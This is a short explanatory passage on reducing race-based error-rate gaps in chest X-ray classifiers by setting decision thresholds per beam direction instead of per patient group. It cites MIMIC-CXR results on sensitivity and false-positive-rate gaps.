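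If a hospital finds a gap in error rates between patient groups at its chosen threshold, it can set a separate threshold for each group, but then it needs to know each patient's group to classify an image. Setting a threshold for each beam direction instead avoids that requirement. Lotter tested this on MIMIC-CXR. In the figures that Lotfinia and colleagues reproduce, the race gap in sensitivity fell from 7.7 to 4.2 percentage points for one model and from 7.5 to 5.4 for another. The second model's gap in false-positive rate fell only from 10.9 to 10.5 points, so the hospital should recheck both error rates after any change.
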